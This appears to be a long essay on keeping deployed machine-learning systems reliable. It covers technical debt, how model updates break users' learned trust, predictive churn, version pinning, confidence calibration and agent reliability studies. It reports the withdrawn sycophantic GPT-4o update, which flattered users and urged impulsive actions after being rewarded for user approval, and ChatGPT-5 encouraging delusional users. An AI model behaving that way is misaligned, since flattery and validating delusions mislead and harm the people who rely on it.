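The best-known checklist for this purpose is the ML Test Score, which Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published in 2017. It has 28 tests, split equally among data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team with perfect data tests and no monitoring scores zero. This is sensible because good data tests would not have helped Anthropic find its misdirected requests. But the score measures how carefully a team works rather than how much debt it has, so a team could score well even if an undeclared consumer was reading its logs.

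Deleting unneeded inputs, instructions and code is often the easiest way to reduce technical debt. An input that the model no longer needs cannot break it once developers have removed it, and xAI could not have revived its old instructions if it had already deleted them. Few engineers are promoted for deleting code, so Sculley and colleagues want teams to reward simplification as much as gains in accuracy. The Claude incident is a reason to delete one thing at a time, test the system after each deletion and keep a way to undo it.

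Clear ownership of a model's outputs helps guard against undeclared consumers. If every program needs permission to read the model's scores, the owners have a list of people to warn before they recalibrate. They can also run the old and new versions side by side and tell each consumer how many of its decisions would change. In the hospital example, that comparison would have revealed the 15 missing pages before any patient was affected. Permissions slow people down, and an engineer in a hurry may still copy the scores from a colleague's spreadsheet, but the delay seems well worth it for a model that affects patients' treatment.

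Monitoring can catch some of what remains. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted rate of an event with the actual rate, and limiting how many actions of one kind a system can take before a person investigates. The comparison would have missed the silent alarm because recalibration brought the two rates closer together, and an upper limit on pages would have missed it because pages fell. The hospital needed a lower limit that would set off an alert when pages dropped from 40 a week to 25.

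Teams often rely on quicker fixes. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) kept their systems reliable by putting people on call, returning to earlier models when something went wrong and writing elaborate rules to block bad outputs. These fixes are useful in an emergency, but a rule written to catch one model's mistakes may block correct answers from its replacement. Much of what the engineers knew about their data pipelines was also undocumented "tribal knowledge". If the engineer who chose 0.70 leaves the hospital, colleagues may have no record of why.

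## What happens to users when the model is updated?

The hospital's paging program started missing patients because the model behind it became more accurate. Updates can cause a similar problem for users. Someone who works with a model for months learns which of its answers to trust, and an update can make that knowledge out of date even if it improves the model.

### A better model and a worse team

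Suppose an analyst works with a model that labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. Out of 100 images a day, the model gets the 80 taken in daylight right and the 20 taken at night wrong. The analyst has learned to accept the daylight labels and check the night ones, which she always corrects, so together they get all 100 right. Then the developers release a new version that gets 85 images right. It labels 15 of the night images correctly but gets 10 of the daylight images wrong, and the analyst still accepts those labels without checking them.

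| Images | What the analyst does | Old model right | New model right | Team right, old model | Team right, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 by day | Accepts | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 20 by night | Checks and corrects | 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 | | 80 | 85 | 100 | 90 |

The model's improvement on night images doesn't raise the team's score, because the analyst was already correcting its mistakes on those images. The analyst corrects none of the model's ten new errors.

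Backward compatibility is the share of cases an old model got right that its replacement also gets right. Here it is 70/80, or 0.875. The analyst could not have worked this out from the two accuracy scores, because a new model that is right on 85 images might be right on all 80 images the old model got right, or on as few as 65 of them.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) tested how updates affect people. Workers labelled objects with help from a program called Marvin, whose recommendations were initially right 80% of the time. They could accept a recommendation or pay for the correct answer, which stood in for doing the task themselves. The researchers then made Marvin more accurate. Teams did better if the update was compatible with the old version, but worse if it introduced new errors, even though Marvin was more accurate overall. Workers also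 found it easier to learn where Marvin failed when the failures followed a simple rule with no randomness. The setting was artificial, since few real operators can buy a guaranteed right answer, but the experiment shows that the kind of loss calculated in the drone example also occurs with human users.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to train more compatible updates. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. They add a second term:

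total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right.

A larger λ makes training penalise new errors more heavily. Simulated updates in three high-stakes fields showed that developers could use this objective to trade accuracy against compatibility.

A less accurate update can be better for the team. Say the developers of the drone model have a second candidate that is right on only 83 images but breaks only two of the daylight ones. If each error counts as 1, the total loss is 15 + 10λ for the first candidate, 17 + 2λ for the second and 20 for the old model. The second candidate has the lowest loss when λ is between 0.25 and 1.5. It is two points less accurate than the first, but the team gets 98 images right with it instead of 90. If λ is above 1.5, the old model has the lowest loss and the developers have no update to release.

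The penalty also gives equal weight to every answer the old model got right, though an operator loses nothing when an update breaks an answer she never trusted. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. At best, this improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7%, with large differences between users.

### Why retraining changes individual answers

Developers rarely intend to break particular answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses the term predictive churn for the share of cases on which an old and a new model disagree. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can range from 1% to 19%. Per 100 cases, it is lowest when the new model corrects one error and changes nothing else, and highest when it corrects all ten old errors and makes nine new ones. In the drone example, 25 labels change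 and the number of correct labels rises by five.

Some churn occurs even if the training data stay the same, which is another case of underspecification. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a small image classifier on one dataset. Every copy was right about 92% of the time, but two copies typically disagreed on 8% of the images. Giving the copies the same starting parameters cut this to just under 6%. Showing them the images in the same order as well removed all disagreement on ordinary processors. On graphics chips, which most developers use, the copies still disagreed on 3.7% of the images, because tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic made the parameters diverge within 100 training steps.

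New data add to the churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of models on different random resamples of the same data, for nine tasks in chemistry. On average, two such models differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. A classifier in effect draws a line between its categories, and a few different training examples can shift the line slightly, so that cases near it change category in both directions. Newly right and newly wrong answers largely cancel out in the average accuracy, but a user who depends on one of those answers still sees it change. An ordinary update would probably cause less churn, since the datasets in the study were small and two resamples shared only about 40% of their examples.

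Averaging five models trained on different resamples cut the disagreement between model versions by 40–54% without reducing accuracy, but required five times as much training. Another option, which requires less training, is to retrain once more and review the cases where the two versions differ most. Reviewing the 30% of cases with the largest differences caught between 58% and 100% of the changed labels. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam and Haibe-Kains, 2023) proposes keeping the old model and combining its output with the new one's.

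An updated language model can also get questions wrong that its predecessor answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, while its more accurate successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey. The researchers call this a negative flip and looked for a signal that would predict such flips, but none worked across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence predicted flips well on multiple-choice questions, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which users often lack, it did little better than guessing.

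### When the provider makes the change

A hospital that trains its own model chooses when to replace it. But many organisations use a language model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model without changing its name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

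Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime, leaving out any with small factors, and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime". The later version of the paper includes non-primes of every kind, many of them even and easy to recognise, and still shows a fall in accuracy. Both results can be correct, since the March model seems to have classified easy numbers correctly and guessed at hard ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a user's workflow even if the model has lost no ability.

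### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

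OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

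OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so did not announce it in advance. Someone who used ChatGPT to check business plans, and had learned roughly how much to trust its approval, had no warning that it had started to approve more readily.

### Changes since then

Updates can also repair this kind of fault without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested how ChatGPT-5, accessed through its API (the connection that other programs use), responded to simulated users with delusional ideas. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the delusion, as helpful ones. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name had not changed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and a language model as the grader, but such a large reversal is unlikely to come from the grading alone.

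Some model names can point to newer versions over time, but providers also offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested one of these, GPT-4.1, twice, a year apart. In each test, the model made 5,400 decisions about how much to invest in a fictional company, with only the founder's name and university varying. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and its preference for French names disappeared. The overall pattern changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks after the second test showed no detectable change. This is fair evidence that a fixed name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, but the records from 2025 don't show which version answered.

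Announced updates are easier to study than unannounced ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that grade essays and found that a standard measure of scoring agreement rose when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by more when it went to 4.6. A school that upgraded each time would have had its essays graded differently by each version.

### Fixed versions

The simplest defence is version pinning, which means requesting one exact version instead of the newest. It prevents the most obvious surprises and takes almost no effort, so any organisation with a high-stakes use should do it. But the provider controls how long the version lasts. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual limit at twelve to eighteen months after release, and advises treating every move to a new model as a full release, with fresh validation.

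Facchini read the policies of six providers and hosts and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice. OpenAI's stated period was six months, but it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1, and Mistral did the same with one of its models. No contract guaranteed a stable model. Anthropic's promise was the firmest, but it doesn't cover the servers, safety filters or default settings. An organisation that needs a model to stay the same for years should therefore run an open model on its own machines and keep the surrounding software unchanged too.

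### Regression tests on the user's own cases

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie et al., 2021), a paper on language software, suggests building the test set from critical uses. For the analyst, these would include the daylight images she accepts without checking. If an update breaks 2% of such cases, a set of 50 tests has a 64% chance of including at least one broken case, and a set of 150 has a 95% chance.

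*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one, and counting how often the system switches between outcomes such as answering and passing the case to a person. That count would miss an answer that used to give the right dose and now gives a wrong one, so users also have to check the content. They have to check the format too, because a change in it could stop the program that reads the output. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude model wrote code in JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data.

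Some differences between versions are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 comparison, the same GPT version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A tester should therefore ask the old version every question twice before attributing a 5% difference to the update. Running a few fixed questions every day also helps detect unannounced changes. The essay researchers used this method and learned within hours that their provider had restricted access to one of the models.

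### Silent running and gradual release

In silent parallel running, the old and new models receive the same live cases, but nobody acts on the new model's output. This is probably the best defence for a team like the analyst's. After one day, she would have 25 disagreements between the models to review, and would find the ten daylight errors among them before any did harm. The test uses real operating conditions, and the team doesn't have to guess which cases matter. However, it doubles the computing cost, misses cases that both models get wrong, and can't show how people will respond to the new output.

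An organisation that keeps both models running can send the riskiest cases back to the old one, which avoids some of the new model's errors but brings back some of its own. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

Gradual release gives the new model to a small share of users first and expands if nothing goes wrong. It limits the number of people harmed and, unlike silent running, shows how people react. Even so, a release to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would still have reached five million people. Gradual release also works only if someone measures the right thing, and OpenAI's trial with a small group measured mainly what users liked. It can also cause problems in a hospital, where a nurse who covers two wards may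 have to remember which version each one uses.

### Telling operators what changed

A useful notice describes where the new errors are. If the analyst learns that the new version mislabels vehicles parked under trees, she can start checking those images the same morning, but hearing only that accuracy has risen to 85% may lead her to trust the daylight labels even more.

The value of the warning depends on how long the user would take to discover the change herself. Suppose she takes five days, and 50 wrong labels get through in that time. After that, if she can recognise the images the new model gets wrong, she has 15 to check each day instead of 20. If one wrong label is as bad as the effort of 20 checks, the 50 wrong labels are equivalent to 1,000 checks, and saving five checks a day takes another 200 days to make up for them. If the developers release another update after six months that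 breaks different images, the first update will never make up for the harm. With a good warning, she benefits from the first update from the day it is released.

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. But developers can describe only the new errors they have found, so a notice is most useful after a regression test or a silent run. If the new errors follow no pattern, a notice won't help much, and the analyst has to check everything or keep using the old model.

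### Does freezing a model just preserve its faults?

An organisation that keeps an old model out of caution also keeps its known faults. These faults matter more when nobody is catching them. The old drone model's night errors took up the analyst's time but never reached anyone else, so she could wait for a better update. A user with delusional ideas is in no position to correct a chatbot that encourages those ideas, and anyone who had stayed on the August version of ChatGPT-5 would have kept that behaviour. Hospitals that stay with the first Epic sepsis model are also using the weaker of the two versions.

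The conditions in which a model is used also keep changing after the model is frozen. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies in which clinical prediction models became markedly worse when nobody recalibrated or revalidated them.

Pinning a model version is therefore best used to schedule updates, not to avoid them altogether. An organisation can set an expiry date when it adopts a version, and start running the successor silently well before then. If it discovers a dangerous fault that operators can't catch, it may not have time for a long trial, but it can stop using the model for the affected cases while it tests the replacement. It can also keep the old version ready in case the replacement is worse.

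## Can anyone tell in advance when a system will fail?

A silent trial would show the analyst roughly how many wrong labels to expect from a new model, but every morning she would still have to decide which of the 100 images to check. She could go by the model's confidence scores, a forecast from a second model, a warning from the engineers who maintain the system, or her own sense of where the model goes wrong.

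### The system's own confidence

Many systems can attach a confidence score, such as 80%, to each output. Calibration is how closely these scores match actual success rates. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores rank successes above failures. Researchers measure it with the AUC, as they do for sepsis alarms, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

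Suppose agent A reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 out of 100. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which tasks to check. Agent B also succeeds on 80 out of 100. It reports 95% confidence on 80 of the tasks and gets 76 of those right. It reports 20% on the other 20 and gets four right. Agent C sorts the tasks into the same two groups as B but reports 60% and 50%.

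| Agent | Confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score | Errors left if a person does the 20 least certain tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 16 |
| B | 95% or 20% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 4 |
| C | 60% or 50% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 4 |

The calibration column is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success. Agent C's gaps are 35 points on 80 tasks and 30 points on 20, for an average of 34 points. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For agent A it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and 1 minus 0.16 is 0.84.

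The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, and an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But the less useful agent can get the better score. A scores better than C, even though C's confidence leads a person to 16 of the 20 errors and A's leads to only four, by luck.

An analyst with time for a fixed number of checks needs discrimination. Calibration matters when she sets a threshold. If one wrong label is as bad as the work of ten checks, she should check any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which means any with confidence below 90%. With B she would check 20 labels, but with C she would check all 100 unless she had worked out from past results that "60%" means 95%.

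### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, withholding an answer and handing the case to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as a success if the system lacks the support for a sound conclusion. Many tests count it as a failure. Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* mentions OpenAI's argument that language models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If the test deducts four points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, satisfies p > 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 80%.

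A system that abstains on everything makes no errors, so testers have to report how many cases a system handles along with its error rate. When a system abstains, a person with the time and skill to handle the case has to take over, and such a person may be hard to find during an emergency.

### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test suite, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the other, tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent tried each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, changed the format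 of the data, or made a fifth of the agent's calls to other software go wrong. The twelve measures fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same cost | Agents chose similar actions but in varying order, and outcomes varied too |
| Robustness | Accuracy after software faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with faults and formats, but rewording hurt several |
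| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration improved, while discrimination gave mixed results |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of violations | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 0 when p is 0.5, 0.36 when p is 0.8, and 1 when p is 0 or 1. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first fails on a fixed set of tasks that its operators can learn.

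The team's original formula gave zero to every task where the five runs did not all agree. Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. Five runs are still a small sample, so the measure scores erratic agents somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task can't split five runs equally, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

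Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page for GAIA, shows a similar pattern when its figures are averaged over agents of similar accuracy.

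| Agents on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate | 74% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Middle seven | 45% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Four least accurate | 24% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination, 0.57. Chance may explain part of this, since its failures amount to only about 34 of the 165 questions.

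Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues plausibly suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their runs differ more. But the consistency formula also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, tied for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA. Its failures are easy to predict, but that mainly helps an operator decide not to deploy it.

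The team uses the Brier score to summarize predictability, and by this measure the agents' stated confidence added little. An agent with accuracy a that reported a every time would score 1 − a(1 − a). For the most accurate agent this is about 0.84, but its actual score was 0.80. By this rough calculation, only two of the 15 agents clearly did better on GAIA than if they had reported their own average accuracy every time. An operator with good test records should therefore usually trust the average accuracy over the agent's stated percentages, though the percentages may still help to rank the answers.

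On tau-bench, most agents' confidence scores were poor even for ranking the tasks. Setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence worked about as well as setting aside tasks at random, except for modest gains with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Princeton University reports a discrimination of 0.567 for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, so the improvement on tau-bench started from close to chance.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability did not improve nearly as fast, and on GAIA GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page of results for GPT-5.5, lists the model's overall consistency as 0.61 on one suite and 0.84 on the other, so a buyer who had tested it on only one would have badly misjudged its consistency on the other.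 By late November 2026 the tracker had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished the task, because ordinary customers can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities. Someone with better access might get better forecasts. Confidence reported after the task can help a person who checks an answer before using it, but it comes too late if the agent has already paid a refund. Pan and colleagues propose sending every such action through a separate program that the agent cannot switch off and that asks a person to confirm the riskier ones.

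### Faulty tests of predictability

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on all 50 tasks and gets 45, or 90%, right. If the key marks 12 of those correct answers as wrong, the agent's measured success rate drops to 33 out of 50, or 66%, and its confidence seems 24 points too high.

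Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 sound tasks for their main results. Compared with results on the full set, predictability improved the most, mostly because calibration improved. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same answer five times will get the same mark each time, even if the mark is wrong. But with only 26 tasks, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and repeating the same tasks does not make them more representative.

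On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file stored beside the question or on websites that hosted copies of the test. These leaks could distort predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that has looked up the answer will probably be right and has good reason to be confident. The team closed the leaks before publishing the final results.

### A forecast from a second model

A second model can predict whether the first will fail before the first starts work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such a model, called an assessor, which bases its predictions on what each question demands. They wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, five are fields of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual a question is and how much separate work it contains.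 A language model then used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The same scales also measure the abilities of the system under test. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a system might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. An operator can see that the system will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability is only 2.

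To make the forecasts, the team trained a standard statistical program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used the average meaning of the words. The table gives each method's discrimination, averaged over 15 language models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

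| Questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new test suites | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A forecast based only on a model's average accuracy would score 0.5 throughout. Forecasts from the demand ratings were also well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new suites. Once the questions had ratings, the program took four seconds per model to train, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned language model.

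The forecasts became less dependable on unfamiliar questions given to a capable model, which is where an operator would need them most. Discrimination for OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the questions right, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new suites, while for the less accurate GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the assessor few examples of the best models failing. Harder questions might fix this, but the experiment doesn't show that they would. All 15 models are now old, and the tests used written questions instead of the long tasks that agents perform. Even so, this seems the most promising kind of forecast for a hospital or an army, because it lets them send a case to a person before the system handles it.

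Asking another copy of the same model to check the answer is easier but gives weaker protection. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two systems each fail on 10% of cases, both will fail on only 1% if their failures are independent, but on the full 10% if they fail on the same cases. Their agreement then gives no warning of an error.

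### What engineers can see coming

Reliability engineers usually try to predict how often a machine will fail and under what conditions, rather than when a particular failure will happen. Pan and colleagues apply these engineers' methods to AI. They argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Test evidence is no longer valid when the model, the data it retrieves or its tools change. A new prompt also counts as a change, so the team should record it and retest whatever it affects.

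Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but only for the configuration that the team tested. If the provider updates the model, the count starts again from zero for the affected parts, and entanglement makes it hard to know which parts those are. A team that edits its prompts every week can't run 3,000 new tests each time, so it has to make fewer changes or admit that its evidence is weaker.

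Before deployment, engineers can list the ways a system might fail, with the likely causes, warning signs and remedies for each. The list should include failures that arise between components. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Engineers can then provoke failures sooner than ordinary use would by running many more tasks, corrupting the inputs or breaking the tools. These tests find more failures than random testing does, but they do not by themselves show how common the failures will be.

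After deployment, engineers monitor a system for drift by looking for signs that operating conditions or performance have changed. They compare new inputs with old ones and count events such as abstentions and human corrections. A lower threshold for investigating catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose doctors normally overrule 10% of a system's 100 daily recommendations, and each decision is independent. If the engineers investigate whenever the daily count reaches 20, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 500 days. But if the true rate rises to 15%, they will take nine days on average to notice. If they investigate at 17, they will notice in about three days on average, but they will have a false alarm about every seven weeks.

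A drift alarm based on outcomes warns of later failures only after early ones have helped set it off, and it can't identify which future recommendations will be wrong. Input checks can be faster because nobody has to wait for outcomes, but a new kind of input may be harmless, and a model may get worse while its inputs look the same. A hospital needs both kinds of check, along with a few test cases with known answers.

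To forecast failures from past incidents, engineers also need to know how much the system was used. Ten failures in 1,000 hours call for a very different plan from ten in 100,000 hours. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies in California left autonomous mode. Because they had the monthly mileage, they could estimate whether the rate per mile was falling. The variance of the counts was about twice what a simple chance model predicts for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. That model assumes that failures arrive independently. The margins of error on the two companies' trends are therefore about 40% and 70% wider than the model implies, and anyone relying on it would have been too sure of the forecast.

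Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical approach applies directly to AI agents. An agent may get the right result by an unsafe route, so what counts as failure is ambiguous, and nobody can list every website or request it will encounter. Pan and colleagues accept that such systems need new measurements, but think the established principles are still a usable foundation. Their programme looks practical now for a sepsis alarm or a bot detector, which has one task and a known stream of inputs. The owners of a general assistant with web access would have to restrict what it may do before they could apply the programme.

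### What users can guess

Users often have only a task's apparent difficulty to help them predict whether a system will fail. For language models this can be a poor guide. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model may solve difficult college mathematics and then struggle with basic arithmetic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, uses a clearer measure of difficulty, which is how long a task takes human experts. METR times the experts on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives each task to AI agents several times. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who knew only that a task would take a person two hours could hardly have predicted the agent's success better than chance. For much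 shorter or longer tasks, the length would have been a better guide.

With experience, users can learn to predict failures that they could not predict from a task's length. This is easiest when the failures follow a simple rule, as in the experiment with the assistant Marvin. On METR's tasks, a user could in time learn which third always fails. In the mixed third, the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

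People also have to find out about failures to learn from them. The analyst can learn that her model performs poorly at night because she checks the night images, but if nobody tells her when a daylight label is wrong, even ten years of experience won't teach her when the model fails in daylight. Small changes in the wording of a request can also make what she has learned less reliable. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the GAIA questions without changing their meaning, several models became markedly less accurate.

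### Will more capable models remove the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that predicting failures matters because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. They accept that nobody would need to predict the failures of a perfect agent, since it would be consistent and could truthfully report complete certainty every time.

Capability is growing fast. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. These numbers are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours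 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A system that fails half the time is of little use in a high-stakes job without a person to check it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter but have grown at a similar pace. These aren't fully separate from the 50% horizons, because METR fits one simple curve to all the results, and doing better on very hard tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon (METR, 2026). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would need many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Supporting a 99% success rate would take about 300 tasks without a failure.

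That curve gives a rough idea of the gap. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so that the model's odds of success are 1 to 1 on tasks of 27 hours, or more than three days' work, and 4 to 1 on tasks of 5.4 hours. If each further fivefold cut in task length also quadruples the odds, the model would be 99% dependable only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

By the same calculation, if the whole curve moves with the 50% horizon, the failure rate on a one-hour task falls from about 5.5% to 1% after the horizon doubles three times, which takes about 11 months. For a fixed task that can tolerate some errors, a better model may therefore help more than better confidence scores. If a person handles 20 of every 100 tasks, an agent that is right 98% of the time but has no discrimination would leave 1.6 errors, compared with four for Agent B, which has excellent discrimination.

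Agents may improve more slowly at real work than these tests suggest. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's results give 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google found. The ratios are rough because the three sets of tasks differ, but gaps this large give an organisation good reason to measure failures on its own cases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation takes judgement that is hard to score automatically, and many decisions in a hospital or a command post depend on the same kind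 of judgement.

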